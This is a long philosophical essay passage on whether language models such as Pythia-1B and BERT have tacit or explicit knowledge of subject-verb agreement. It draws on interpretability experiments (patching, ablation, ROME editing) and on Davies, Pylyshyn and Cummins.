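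The experiments suggest that the problem arises in practice as well as in the proof. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible, non-linear mappings on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot complete the sentences about John and Mary. The mappings still reached 100% accuracy for an algorithm that solves the task. Linear mappings were much less accurate at first, and in Pythia-410M their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training.

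One reply is therefore to allow only linear mappings. This is reasonable for agreement, since a single direction strongly influences the verb in several models. But it assumes that the network encodes the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that networks encode some other information non-linearly. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may partly learn the task.

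Another reply is to test the mapping on new inputs. The proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that it can be learned from limited examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned mapping failed on the new names.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this to the older philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Early answers required only a suitable mapping from the system's states to the computation's states. Critics objected that this made it trivially easy for a system to qualify. Geiger and colleagues argue that such questions are best approached through generalisation and prediction. On this view, a mapping found with some nouns and verbs would be more credible if it predicted the effects of interventions in sentences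 with other nouns and verbs.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings can still mislead, using the gender of the subject as an example. In a made-up network with two activations, the first is −2 for masculine subjects and 2 for feminine ones, and no later step uses it. The second is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, and determines the verb. "The man" then gives (−2, 1) and "The woman" gives (2, 1). Patching "The man" from "The woman" along a direction that combines the two activations, (1, −1) scaled to length 1, gives (0, −1). The network now predicts "are", as if the subject's gender determined the verb's number.

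The earlier dispute over patched directions concerned a pathway that is normally inactive. Here the patch changes the verb through an activation that the network uses all the time, so checking for unusual activations might not reveal the problem. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found such false features in agreement and in two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. A link between gender and verb number is obviously wrong, because the unpatched model does not continue "The woman" with "are". A false link between the subject's number and the verb's would be much harder to notice, because the two are correlated in the model's behaviour.

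### The best place to edit

In the early 2020s, researchers used localisation to decide which weights to edit to change a fact in a language model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly.

Hase and colleagues located each fact with Causal Tracing, which adds noise to the subject's embedding, for example "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer predicts the right answer. It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Next, they used the editing method ROME to change the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer.

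Facts that tracing located more strongly at layer 6, the usual layer for editing, were not easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing strength and editing success was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Editing worked so well at almost every layer that there was little variation between facts for tracing to explain, but other measures of success and other editing methods gave similar results.

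Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They think tracing and editing are used to answer different questions, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong about where the model carries information.

The same caution applies to agreement, although facts may differ from grammatical rules and changing weights differs from patching activations. If an intervention in one layer switches the verb between singular and plural, it shows that this layer can control the verb's number, but other layers might control it equally well.

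### Looking for what recurs

If the parts vary from run to run, one option is to focus on what independently trained models have in common, as Schiffman proposes. An example is the single axis for agreement in six language models.

In a simpler experiment, Schiffman trained three very small transformers to predict a random four-state process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The three networks had almost unrelated weights. Each relied on just 3 of its 64 dimensions, and these pointed in nearly unrelated directions across networks, at angles of 75 to 90 degrees. But after Schiffman statistically matched the dimensions, the networks' activations correlated at about 0.99. In all three, the activations also changed from one step to the next in a way that closely matched the original process. Looking for the same directions in each network would have missed that they were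 all doing the same thing.

Whether two mechanisms count as the same still depends on the level of description. Schiffman trained three other transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, and all of them used rotations, but not the same set. With further training, the number of dimensions they used grew from about 15 to 50 as the networks added redundant versions of the same computation. Training can therefore spread a mechanism out as well as concentrate it, as it did with the agreement neurons in Pythia.

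*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the mapping between a network and an algorithm is not unique, and compares circuits using simplified representations of them instead of matching their parts directly.

This approach does not provide much of what a search for a location was supposed to provide, because an axis shared by six models does not identify the neurons and heads that produce the signal in any one of them. Someone trying to find out why Pythia-1B makes attraction errors would still need to study Pythia-1B. The axis is also near the output, so finding it in every model is less surprising than finding a shared way of identifying the subject would be.

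A shared axis may not reveal how the network is organised either, because a network with 96 separate links between nouns and verbs could send all their results along one axis, just as a network with a single agreement step could. Schiffman acknowledges that testing whether a set of directions is necessary, sufficient and controllable is not enough to describe a mechanism, and that for complex tasks it is not obvious in advance which common properties to look for.

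### A checklist for a claimed location

1. Does the claim name the model, the training run and the training step? If it is meant to apply more widely, did the researchers repeat the search in other runs?
2. Does it specify the kind of part and the word position, and list what the search left out?
3. Did the researchers both ablate and patch the part, and look for backups that could take over?
4. Does a different search method, or a different reasonable set of choices, find mostly the same parts?
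5. Does the result hold for new nouns, new verbs and new sentence structures?
6. Does the same search fail, as it should, on an untrained network and for a rule that the model does not follow, such as one linking the subject's gender to the verb's number?
7. If the claim is about an algorithm, is there a specific rival, and an intervention for which the two predict different verbs?

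## Whether the located mechanism counts as tacit knowledge

A network has tacit knowledge of agreement in Davies's sense only if it meets his three constraints: semantic description, causal systematicity and syntactic structure. Budding applies them to facts and not to the agreement experiments, so applying them here goes beyond Budding's argument.

### Is "plural subject" a semantic description?

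Davies requires only that an input register or represent something, so it does not matter that grammatical number does not always match meaning, as with "scissors". A language model's input states register words, and being plural is a fact about a word, much as being in Paris is a fact about a tower. The dispute behind Davies's account also began with Chomsky's claims about grammar, so it would be odd if this requirement excluded grammar.

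This constraint is easy to meet, since even a look-up table with words as inputs meets it. The choice of description matters more for causal systematicity, because it determines which cases the common cause has to cover. We don't know whether the plural detectors in Pythia-1B respond to a noun's plural form or to its referring to several things, since the two go together for most nouns. Comparing their activations on "chairs" and "furniture" would help separate the two, because "furniture" is grammatically singular even when it refers to several chairs.

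### One cause behind many noun-verb pairs

In Pythia-1B, the best candidate for a causal common factor is the single direction that accounts for the whole effect of layer 13's head 7 on the verb. The circuit also works for nouns and verbs that were not used in the search. When Yao and colleagues tested 36 new pairs of verb forms, the model's average agreement gap was 2.19. Patching the circuit changed it to −1.51, and changing the subject's number changed it to −2.16. A network with a separate link for each noun and verb would not respond like this, because the links for "runs" would be outside the circuit. These are averages, so a few of the 36 verbs might not respond this way.

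Each verb form also has its own weights in the network's last transformation, so the model may convert the head's signal into a score separately for each verb. The signal would still be a common factor, because one change to it would affect every verb's score.

The plural detectors are nearly inactive after singular nouns. Their inactivity can still count as a common cause of the model choosing "is", strange as that may seem, because what matters for Davies is whether changing the state changes the outcome. The patching experiments ran in both directions, and giving a plural sentence the activations from a singular one moved the model towards the singular verb.

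Other results are evidence against a single cause for the whole rule. The circuit largely fails when an adverb comes before the verb, although the model still chooses the correct form. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number, and GPT-2 may have a separate mechanism for verbs that directly follow their subjects. In BERT, reversing number at the subject had no effect when another verb in the sentence, such as "admires", also showed the subject's number.

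A common factor should also not affect unrelated cases. Yao and colleagues scored only the choice between two verb forms, which can't show whether other predictions changed. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked at a wider range of words in studying how BERT makes words like "this" and "those" agree with nouns. They used gradients to find the most important neurons for each of 283 pairings of these words with nouns. One neuron was among the most important for every pairing with "these" or "those", and for none with "this" or "that".

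Setting this neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words that weren't used to find it, such as "several" and "both". But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is correct with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. It might instead carry a plural signal that BERT uses for several purposes, since a plural noun does make "scattered" more likely. Either way, the neuron isn't specific to agreement. It also isn't essential, because suppressing such neurons changed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices.

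Pythia-1B is therefore largely causally systematic relative to the pattern "verbs agree with their subjects across a prepositional phrase or relative clause", but much less so relative to the unrestricted rule.

### Does a number direction satisfy the syntactic constraint?

Davies required a shared property, and Budding's candidate for it is nearness between word embeddings. A number direction seems a better candidate, because it groups "keys" with "elephants" rather than with "key". Budding does not discuss number directions, so this comparison adds to Budding's argument.

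Plural nouns share a property in the relevant sense if they fall on one side of a boundary along the direction and the next step responds to that, even though their exact values differ. Similarly, a vending machine can recognise one-euro coins that differ in weight, as long as their weights fall within a range that excludes other coins.

A more serious objection is that the direction might arise too late to be a property of the input. If the network creates it during processing, an earlier step must already have grouped the plural nouns together, and we would have to ask what property that step responded to. We could avoid this question by calling the activations at a later layer the "input", but then almost any network would count as having tacit knowledge. Even in a network that looked up each answer separately, all sentences that lead to "are" have something in common just before the output.

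BERT's embedding layer already encodes number. Hao and Linzen reversed this encoding at the subject in sentences with no other clue to the subject's number. Reversing it at any layer from the embedding to layer 6 reduced accuracy almost to zero. It is less clear whether Pythia-1B's embedding encodes number, because the MLP in layer 0 may construct the number feature.

Even in BERT, however, the embedding encodes only that a noun is plural. The embedding of "cabinets" contains the same information about number in "The cabinets" as in "The key to the cabinets", where "cabinets" must not determine the verb's number. Hao and Linzen suggest that BERT treats number as a feature of the subject word, not of the sentence, until about layer 9, provided there is no second clue. The network represents the sentence as having a plural *subject* only after it has selected the right noun and moved that noun's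 number to the position where it predicts the verb.

So a number direction comes closer than nearness to what Davies asked for, but it satisfies the constraint in two stages. Plural nouns share a property early, and sentences with plural subjects share one later. Attention connects the two stages by selecting the subject. Researchers know much less about what this selection depends on than about the number signal. Until they know this, we can't say that a property of the input guarantees the right processing, which is what Davies wanted the constraint to ensure.

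### Budding's evidence from edited facts

Budding's own evidence comes from experiments by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first used Causal Tracing on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject of each statement lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations in layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points, and at that token MLPs contributed more to the effect than attention did.

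They then edited facts with ROME, which treats part of an MLP as a memory. The key *k* is the pattern of neuron activations at the end of a name like "Eiffel Tower", and the value *v* is what the MLP adds to the stream in response. ROME searches for a value that makes the model give a chosen false answer, then changes the MLP's weights *W* to produce it:

new *W* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, so that new *W* × *k* = *v*

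Here *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which helps limit the effect on them. Λ is a list of numbers that makes the second equation true.

Meng and colleagues tested generalisation with paraphrases of the edited fact, and specificity with similar subjects for which the old answer is still correct, such as other landmarks in Paris after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The table shows how often the model gave the desired answer a higher probability than the other one.

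| Test | GPT-2 XL before | GPT-2 XL after | GPT-J before | GPT-J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer, original wording | 22.2% | 100.0% | 16.3% | 99.9% |
| New answer, paraphrases | 24.7% | 96.4% | 18.6% | 99.1% |
| Old answer, similar subjects | 78.1% | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.9% |

Budding takes these results as preliminary evidence that the edited MLP works as a causal common factor for all the wordings of a fact, and cites the scores below 100% as a reason for caution. But the unedited models also score well below 100% on specificity, and editing lowers their scores by only 2.7 and 4.1 points. Ordinary training on the new fact, restricted to one layer, lowered specificity much further, to 40.4% in GPT-2 XL and 10.3% in GPT-J.

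Budding's other cautions are more serious. The same neurons may serve several purposes, a fact may be spread over several layers, and Hase and colleagues found that editing works about as well in layers where tracing did not locate the fact. ROME also searches for whatever value produces the new answer, so its success shows that the MLP can control the answer across many wordings, but not that the original answer came from the MLP.

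Niu and colleagues found that ROME's edits often fail to carry over to synonyms. After an edit changed GPT-2 XL's answer for a toothache to a lawyer, its answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist. The two inputs mean the same thing, so this is evidence against a common factor behind the model's uses of the fact. The edits also often fail in reverse. After an edit changed the model's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, it still continued "Ottawa" with "is the capital of Canada". This is a problem for calling the edited state a belief, but less of a problem for calling it tacit knowledge. A mechanism could be used to answer every question about what Canada's capital is without being used to answer which country Ottawa is the capital of.

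Niu and colleagues also tried ROME on agreement. After they changed "are" to "is" for "The authors near the taxi drivers", GPT-2 XL also produced "The authors near the dancers is", but it still used plural verbs after "The pilots". They take this as evidence that the method changes only associations between particular words. But ROME uses the subject's name to find the memory it changes, and when it is used to edit facts, leaving other subjects unchanged counts as success. A network that stored a singular or plural label for each noun and used one shared agreement step would give the same result if the edit changed only the label for "authors". One could test this by checking whether the edited model also prefers "has" to "have" after "The authors".

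The evidence about agreement is stronger than the evidence about facts in two ways. First, the common factor for agreement must cover any combination of noun and verb, including those not used in the search, whereas for a fact it only has to cover different wordings about one subject. Second, patching uses activations that the model produces on another sentence, so it is more likely to reveal the normal cause than inserting a value optimised to produce a particular answer.

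The evidence about facts has its own advantages. Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 edits in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in GPT-J, and measured the effects on similar subjects directly. In the November 2025 doctoral dissertation *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding uses James Woodward's theory of causal explanation to set criteria for judging such interventions. After applying these criteria to two methods, Budding still calls the evidence that at least one of the methods identifies tacit knowledge "convincing, albeit preliminary". That description seems fair for agreement too, at least for the sentence types in which the circuit works.

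### Tacit knowledge by degree

None of these networks meets the constraints perfectly. Davies anticipated this in 1989, writing that descriptions of networks as having tacit knowledge are only approximately true. One could object that a network which fits such a description only approximately merely conforms to a rule, with some exceptions. Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, discusses a view of this kind from Paul Smolensky. Smolensky holds that a traditional theory of rules describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, but that embodying the rules, even tacitly, is not what makes the network behave as it does.

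The reply is that two things can be approximate here: how well the behaviour fits the rule, and how much of the behaviour depends on one cause. A network with 96 separate links could follow the rule perfectly without any common cause, while a network with one shared step could make many mistakes because it stores the wrong number for some words, as BERT seems to do with rare verbs. Smolensky's view is about explaining behaviour, so behaviour that fits the rule can't refute it alone. Interventions can refute it by showing that one inner state controls the verb in many different sentences.

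Treating tacit knowledge as a matter of degree leaves no natural point at which a network begins to have it. It also requires the right measure of degree. The circuit in Pythia-1B has a sufficiency of 83% on its original sentence type, but patching could produce that score by achieving 83% of the full effect in every sentence, or by achieving the full effect in 83% of sentences and none in the rest. In the first case, one cause contributes to every choice, with help from other parts of the network. In the second, some choices have a different cause altogether, which departs more clearly from what Davies requires. Reporting the effect for each sentence and verb would show which case is closer to the truth.

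### Rules and heuristics

The network may have heuristics that each work in some sentences, rather than a rule. Two examples are "agree with the most recent noun" and "prefer the more common verb form," and many models show signs of both. The circuit could be another heuristic, for verbs that follow a noun phrase or relative clause.

The circuit passes on the subject's number even when the nearest noun has the opposite number, so it isn't just matching the verb to the nearest noun. It also does this for many different verbs, which makes it more like a rule than a list of special cases, even if it does not cover everything.

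The circuit's development also seems to support this. Beckmann and Queloz say that a model has "principled understanding" when it moves from relying on memorised facts to using a circuit that connects them. Their main example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to handle new ones well, often while becoming simpler internally. Yao and colleagues compare this with how agreement became concentrated in fewer neurons during training. The parallel is loose, because performance on new examples improves sharply in grokking, whereas Pythia-1B's accuracy on the test pairs fell slightly as the circuit shrank.

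Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models have "parallel mechanisms" and differ radically from people in this respect. Clark's article describes a "rogue" account, on which a system may have two parts or aspects, only one of which embodies the knowledge that the rule describes. On this account, a model could have tacit knowledge of agreement and also use heuristics.

This makes it harder to explain why the model chose a particular verb. After "The keys to the rooms", a mechanism that follows the subject and a shortcut that follows the most recent noun both favour "are". The model may have tacit knowledge of the rule and still produce "are" here largely because of the shortcut. To attribute the answer to tacit knowledge, a researcher would have to show that the common factor made the difference in that sentence.

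### The word "knowledge"

A state that only helps to choose verb forms seems to lack the concepts and the wide use that people expect of knowledge. Niu and colleagues reject the word "knowledge" for similar reasons. They accept that MLPs store patterns linguists can interpret, but call these patterns "token expression patterns" because editing them does not carry over the way a change in knowledge should.

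One reply is that models do have something like concepts. Beckmann and Queloz credit a model with "conceptual understanding" when an internal feature connects the different ways in which something can appear. Their example is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. A number direction similarly connects "keys", "elephants" and "children", and the one in Gemma 2B works in English and Spanish. In this limited sense, a number direction resembles a concept of plurality.

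But that does not make the state as widely usable as knowledge is. One could test for wider use by patching the direction and checking whether the model then answers differently when asked how many keys there are, or refers to them as "it" instead of "they". If only the verb changed, the state would be as specialised as the rat's disposition to avoid poisoned food.

Budding's decision to keep the traditional term and set this dispute aside is reasonable, because the experiments would have the same results if we replaced "has tacit knowledge of agreement" with "has a common cause for these verb choices". The term is harmful only if it leads people to expect more than the experiments support, for example that a model with this mechanism must also be able to find agreement errors in a student's essay.

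## Whether finding the rule makes it explicit

If researchers can find the agreement rule in a network and explain how it works, the rule was arguably explicit there all along. Budding partly accepts this in a short passage that uses subject-verb agreement as its example. On Budding's view, a network whose rule researchers have located would know it tacitly in one sense and explicitly in another.

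### One rule, two senses

The argument has six steps:

1. A network's knowledge of a rule is tacit in the *epistemic* sense if an observer cannot simply read the rule off and needs special tools to find it.
2. Finding the agreement rule in a neural network takes such tools.
3. So the network's knowledge of agreement is tacit in the epistemic sense.
4. A network's knowledge of a rule is explicit in the *metaphysical* sense if someone could, in principle, describe and interpret the structure that encodes it.
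5. Researchers who have found and understood that structure have described it, so a description is possible.
6. So the network's knowledge of agreement is explicit in the metaphysical sense.

Steps 3 and 6 do not contradict each other, because "epistemic" refers to what an observer can find out and "metaphysical" to what the network itself is like. Knowledge would be tacit in the metaphysical sense only if nobody could say, even in principle, what the structures behind the behaviour represent. Budding offers this second distinction tentatively, and the rest of the paper does not depend on it.

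A few paragraphs before step 6, Budding denies that neural networks have explicit rules. Budding uses "explicit" there in another sense, for a rule that a system retrieves from a store and acts on. A located agreement rule could be explicit in the metaphysical sense without being explicit in this one, so the denial need not conflict with step 6.

### Better tools, same weights

Pythia-1B's weights have not changed since its training ended, but Yao and colleagues published its agreement circuit only in 2026. If someone built a tool that displayed such circuits in a few seconds, with every part correctly labelled, observers could read the rule off the display. The network's knowledge would then no longer be tacit in the epistemic sense, although nothing in the network had changed.

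This is acceptable if "tacit" describes a network's relation to the people studying it. An ancient script can likewise go from undeciphered to deciphered without any change to the inscriptions. But the network produces the same verbs before and after researchers have the tool, so tacitness in this sense can't help explain its behaviour.

Budding notes that reading rules off the source code of conventional software also takes background knowledge, access and technical expertise, so such software differs from a network partly in how much effort this takes. Some programs keep their rules in a database that outsiders can't open. Budding still counts those rules as explicit, because they are explicit to the system. An outside observer can read neither the closed database nor the neural network, so the reason only the database's rules are explicit must be a difference in how the two systems work.

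### Describable without being written down

Step 4 has a different problem. In *Rules and Representations*, a talk about Chomsky's view of grammar, Pylyshyn (1988) points out that rules describe how planets move, but planets don't look the rules up. Quine makes much the same point about the falling stone. If an accurate description were enough for explicit knowledge, planets would have it of the laws of motion.

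Budding's version excludes the planets because it requires a *semantic* description, one that covers what the system's parts represent, and a planet's mass represents nothing. Pylyshyn concedes that planets are not the best example, for much the same reason, and offers human vision instead. Indefinitely many three-dimensional scenes could produce the same flat image, yet the visual system usually settles on one, generally the right one. It behaves as though it assumed that light comes from above and that distance changes gradually across most of the image.

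The states of the visual system do represent things, and these assumptions are easy to put into words. But according to Pylyshyn, nobody believes that the system uses explicit representations of them. They are implicit in its structure, which limits it to interpretations that fit them. Sherlock Holmes, by contrast, uses beliefs about the criminal mind to interpret clues. New information about the crime would change his conclusions in a way that made sense, but new beliefs don't change the assumptions of early vision.

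By step 4, the visual system would have explicit knowledge that light comes from above. Almost any other information-processing mechanism would also have explicit knowledge once scientists understood it well enough. Step 4 therefore seems to define intelligibility, which a mechanism can have without containing any statement of a rule.

In a footnote, Budding adds that even the metaphysical sense depends partly on the observer. Some structures may be describable only in a specialised vocabulary, rather than in everyday concepts. Agreement illustrates this. Someone without the concept of grammatical number might describe a plural neuron as a detector of "several things", and would be puzzled if it also responded to "scissors".

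The footnote leaves it unclear whose concepts count. If only concepts that observers actually have count, a rule in a network could become explicit because a linguist coined a term, and the metaphysical sense would have the same weakness as the epistemic one. If any possible concept counts, it is hard to think of a structure that would be tacit, since someone could always coin a term for whatever a mechanism responds to.

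There is also some tension with Davies's account. Crediting a network with tacit knowledge of agreement means finding a common cause for the cases that share that pattern, and anyone who has found it can already describe it as the mechanism that makes verbs agree. Yet Budding allows for common causes that have no semantic description, so a semantic description must require interpreting a mechanism's inner states as well as describing its job. If ablating twenty neurons in a network destroyed agreement and nothing else, but no neuron or direction among them corresponded to anything people could name, that network might have metaphysically tacit knowledge. Pythia-1B is different, since its plural detectors are fairly easy to interpret.

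### Rules that a system consults

Philosophers in the debates of the 1980s usually called a rule explicit if the system stored it as an item and consulted it. Daniel Dennett divided representations into explicit, implicit and tacit ones, a division Spitzer (2016) defends in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. For Dennett, information is explicit if the system contains a structured object that expresses it and a mechanism for reading that object. It is implicit if it follows logically from something explicit, and tacit if it is built into the way the system works.

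Under Pylyshyn's more exact condition, a rule is explicitly encoded if its written form maps onto physical states of the system in a way that preserves the rule's structure wherever that structure is supposed to matter. To explicitly encode "if the subject is plural, use the plural form", the system would need one state for "the subject is plural", another for "use the plural form", and a physical relation between them that corresponds to "if".

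Neuron 2069 in Gemma 2B turns a plural signal into a preference for "are". It might seem to meet Pylyshyn's definition, with its incoming weights as the condition and its outgoing weights as the action. Steiner (2005) observes in *Mental Explicitness* that the definition leaves open what sort of mapping is required. If mapping a neuron's weights to a condition and an action is enough, every neuron with a clear function contains an explicit rule.

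The weights of neuron 2069 apply the rule, but no part of the network can take those weights as input, because a transformer's weights act on its activations and are never among them.

Cummins makes the same distinction with a chess program in *Inexplicit Information* (1986). The example comes from Dennett, who had heard a programmer complain that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in that program expressed such a thought. Cummins supposes that the program does contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Even then, the system would merely execute the instruction, much as a rubber band "executes" the rule that it stretches when pulled, and would not believe that it should deploy the queen early. The system does represent the positions of the pieces, because it builds a record of them and reasons from it.

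Conventional computers work this way too. Aizawa (1994), in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*, gives the example of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If the machine does arithmetic, the marks on its tape represent numbers. The instructions that govern what it does appear nowhere on the tape, so its rules are not explicit.

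Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural-network models of the mind, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, explains why some rules have to be wired in. If a system had to consult a rule before every step, it would also need a rule for applying that rule, and so on without end. An entire program can be wired in if it never needs to examine or modify itself, and only the symbols that the machine writes and stores have to be explicit.

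The lack of explicit rules therefore does not distinguish neural networks from conventional computers. The dissertation *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* also rejects this distinction. It then argues that networks cannot implement one kind of rule, which it calls a tacit rule. That sounds like the opposite of Budding's conclusion, but the dissertation has its own definition of "tacit", so the two conclusions may not conflict.

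### Number as data, agreement as machinery

Applied to agreement, Cummins's distinction separates the subject's number from the step that leads from "plural" to "are". The network registers the number, moves it to another word and uses it there, so the number is like the positions of the chess pieces. The step is like the instruction about the queen, which the system carries out without representing it.

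Steiner's own definition supports the same division. Under it, a system explicitly represents something at a given moment if it has a distinct physical structure whose function is to carry that content at that moment. The structure may be spread over many neurons and share them with other structures, as long as it does not coincide completely with another.

A number direction seems to count as explicit, because it takes a particular value while the network processes "The keys to the cabinet", and the later layers respond to that value. The agreement step does not count as explicit, because the weights that carry it out are the same for every text, and many of them probably serve other purposes too. Steiner accepts that content stored in this overlapping way can influence behaviour, but does not call it explicit.

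Even the subject's number may be explicit for only part of the sentence. At the subject, the circuit in Pythia-1B has an active signal only for plurals, so it carries the information that a subject is singular without a separate signal for it. Cummins describes a similar case in a fault-diagnosis program that checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, although its memory may contain no record of this.

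The circuit leaves out most of the network's neurons, though, so there could be an early signal for singular subjects that the search missed.

*ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?* (2025), an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, describes Budding's proposal to look inside a model for representations of concepts, "such as 'Paris' or a grammatical rule". The experiments on agreement have found representations of number and parts of the model that respond to them, but not a representation of the rule.

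The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) discusses a proposal for checking whether a network is safe by going through all of its features one at a time. A list of the features involved in agreement might include "plural subject", but it would not include the rule "verbs agree with their subjects", which depends on how later parts of the network respond to those features. Finding the rule would require studying those responses as well.

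### Ease of use

David Kirsh and Andy Clark proposed a different test of explicitness, based on how readily a system can use a piece of information. Steiner explains that Kirsh still seems to require the information to be separately present in the system, while Clark considers only how easily and in how many ways the system can use it.

By this test, the subject's number becomes more explicit once an attention head has moved it to the word before the verb, where the last layers can use it directly. The agreement step itself does well on one of Clark's two measures, because the network can use it very easily, but badly on the other, because no one has shown that it has more than one use.

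Steiner points out that this definition and the older one lead to opposite conclusions about knowledge that a network stores in its connection weights but is not using. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not call it explicit, because it has no distinct structure of its own, whereas Clark would, provided that the network can draw on it easily. Steiner objects that knowledge can be accessible without being accessed. For example, a language model processing a list of surnames still has the ability to make verbs agree, but it would be odd to say that it is explicitly representing anything about agreement at that moment.

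### Stating the rule and using it

"Explicit knowledge" also has an everyday meaning. In a 2015 encyclopedia article, Davies treats knowledge as explicit when the person who has it can put it into words. By this standard, linguists know the agreement rule explicitly, but most English speakers do not.

Today's chat models easily meet this standard. Their training text includes a great deal of writing about grammar, and they can state the rule, give examples and explain why "The key to the cabinets are" is a common mistake. But this doesn't show that the statement is connected to how they choose verbs. A linguist who can state the rule still says "the keys are" in conversation without thinking about it, presumably by the same process as everyone else. The linguist has acquired an explicit belief about the rule, but the tacit state is still tacit.

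Several studies have compared how models answer questions about grammar with how they use it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested models of the GPT-3.5 generation and earlier by directly measuring which of two sentences or words each model gave a higher probability, and by asking the model about them. The models' answers often differed from the probabilities and were generally less accurate. The two agreed less the further a question was from ordinary next-word prediction. A model could therefore follow a rule in its own text and still misjudge sentences when asked about them.

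Models have since become much better at talking about grammar. In *Large Linguistic Models*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2025) found that OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons in text before it answers, was far better than earlier models at diagramming sentences and working out sound patterns in language data. Such reasoning can improve a model's account of grammar without changing how it picks the verb form in an ordinary sentence.

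In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested whether the verbal judgements of 21 open models are connected to the probabilities they assign. The models were highly accurate on both measures. If a model's verbal judgements drew on its own inner workings, they should predict its probabilities better than they predict those of a very similar model. The researchers found no evidence that they did. The models may be answering from a general knowledge of English grammar that similar models share.

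These studies covered many grammatical patterns and compared only outputs. For agreement, researchers could also ablate the circuit in a chat model and then ask it whether "The keys is old" is correct. If the model made this mistake in its own sentences but still identified it as a mistake when asked, the rule it states and the rule it uses would have separate causes. If it could no longer do either task correctly, the two would probably share some machinery, although the ablation might also have damaged the model's reading of the question.

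### Four test cases

The definitions are easier to compare on particular systems. Take four that all choose "are" after "The keys".

Suppose a programmer writes "if the subject is plural, use the plural form". Some languages use an interpreter, a second program that reads such lines while the program runs. Pylyshyn regards this as a clear case of a rule that is written down and read. A compiler instead translates the line into machine instructions beforehand. Cummins would say that in both cases the agreement program only executes the rule, and a different system does the reading, such as the interpreter or, for compiled code, the processor.

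Compiling can also destroy the structure that Pylyshyn's mapping has to preserve. Suppose the compiler stores "is" and "are" in positions 0 and 1 of a list, and uses the subject's number (0 for singular, 1 for plural) to pick the position. The program still gets every verb right, but no instruction corresponds to "if".

The look-up table stores 96 entries, one for each combination of noun form and verb. The system consults these entries, so the table is fully explicit about individual pairs such as "keys" and "be". It has no entry for the general rule, but someone who knew which nouns were plural could work the rule out from the entries, so the rule is more or less implicit in Dennett's sense.

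**A trained network.** Pythia-1B represents number in its activations and carries out agreement through its weights.

Suppose a language model's prompt begins with the sentence "A verb takes the number of its subject". The network then has activations for the words of the rule, and attention heads at later words can retrieve information from those activations, which they can't do with a rule in the weights.

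A good model would choose "are" even without the instruction, so that choice doesn't show whether the network used the instruction. A false rule, such as "In this text, plural subjects take 'is'", is a better test. If the model then writes "the keys is", and goes back to "are" when researchers block attention to the instruction, the instruction was one of the causes. New information changes Holmes's conclusions in a similar way. The model also needs some way of getting from the instruction to the verb, and that ability has to be built in, for the reason Fodor and Pylyshyn gave.

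Another example from Cummins suggests that the prompted rule would work differently from the learned one. A repairer with the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, check the plug" knows what to do. Someone who knows only that unplugged appliances don't start has to work out what to do, which takes longer and leads to different mistakes. A general statement in a prompt is more like what the second person knows. A model relying on it might typically fail because it stops following the instruction in a long text, whereas the learned mechanism typically fails when there is an attractor.

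The table gives the verdict on each system under each definition.

| The rule is explicit if | Compiled program | Look-up table | Trained network | Rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An observer can read it without special tools | No | Single entries only | No | Yes |
| Someone could in principle describe the structure that encodes it | Yes | Single entries only | Yes | Yes |
| The system consults a stored statement of it | No, but the processor reads the instructions | Single entries only | No | Yes, if the verbs depend on it |
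| The system can use it easily and in many ways | No | No | No | Probably |
| The system can state it | No | No | Chat models can, perhaps from a separate source | Yes |

Every definition except the last classifies the compiled program and the trained network in nearly the same way. Anyone who calls the network's agreement rule explicit because researchers can describe it should therefore be willing to say the same about machine code. That position is consistent, but the word "explicit" then no longer distinguishes the program and the network from the model that has the rule in its prompt.

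Consultation is the better criterion for a question about mechanisms. It doesn't depend on the observer or their tools, and researchers can test it by changing the stored statement and checking whether the verbs change. Its main weakness is that one must first decide what counts as the system, as the compiled program shows. This is easy for Pythia-1B, because nothing inside the network reads its weights as statements. The network represents the subject's number explicitly, at least when the subject is plural. It has the agreement rule only tacitly, to the extent that its verb choices share a cause, and better tools for inspecting it would not change that.
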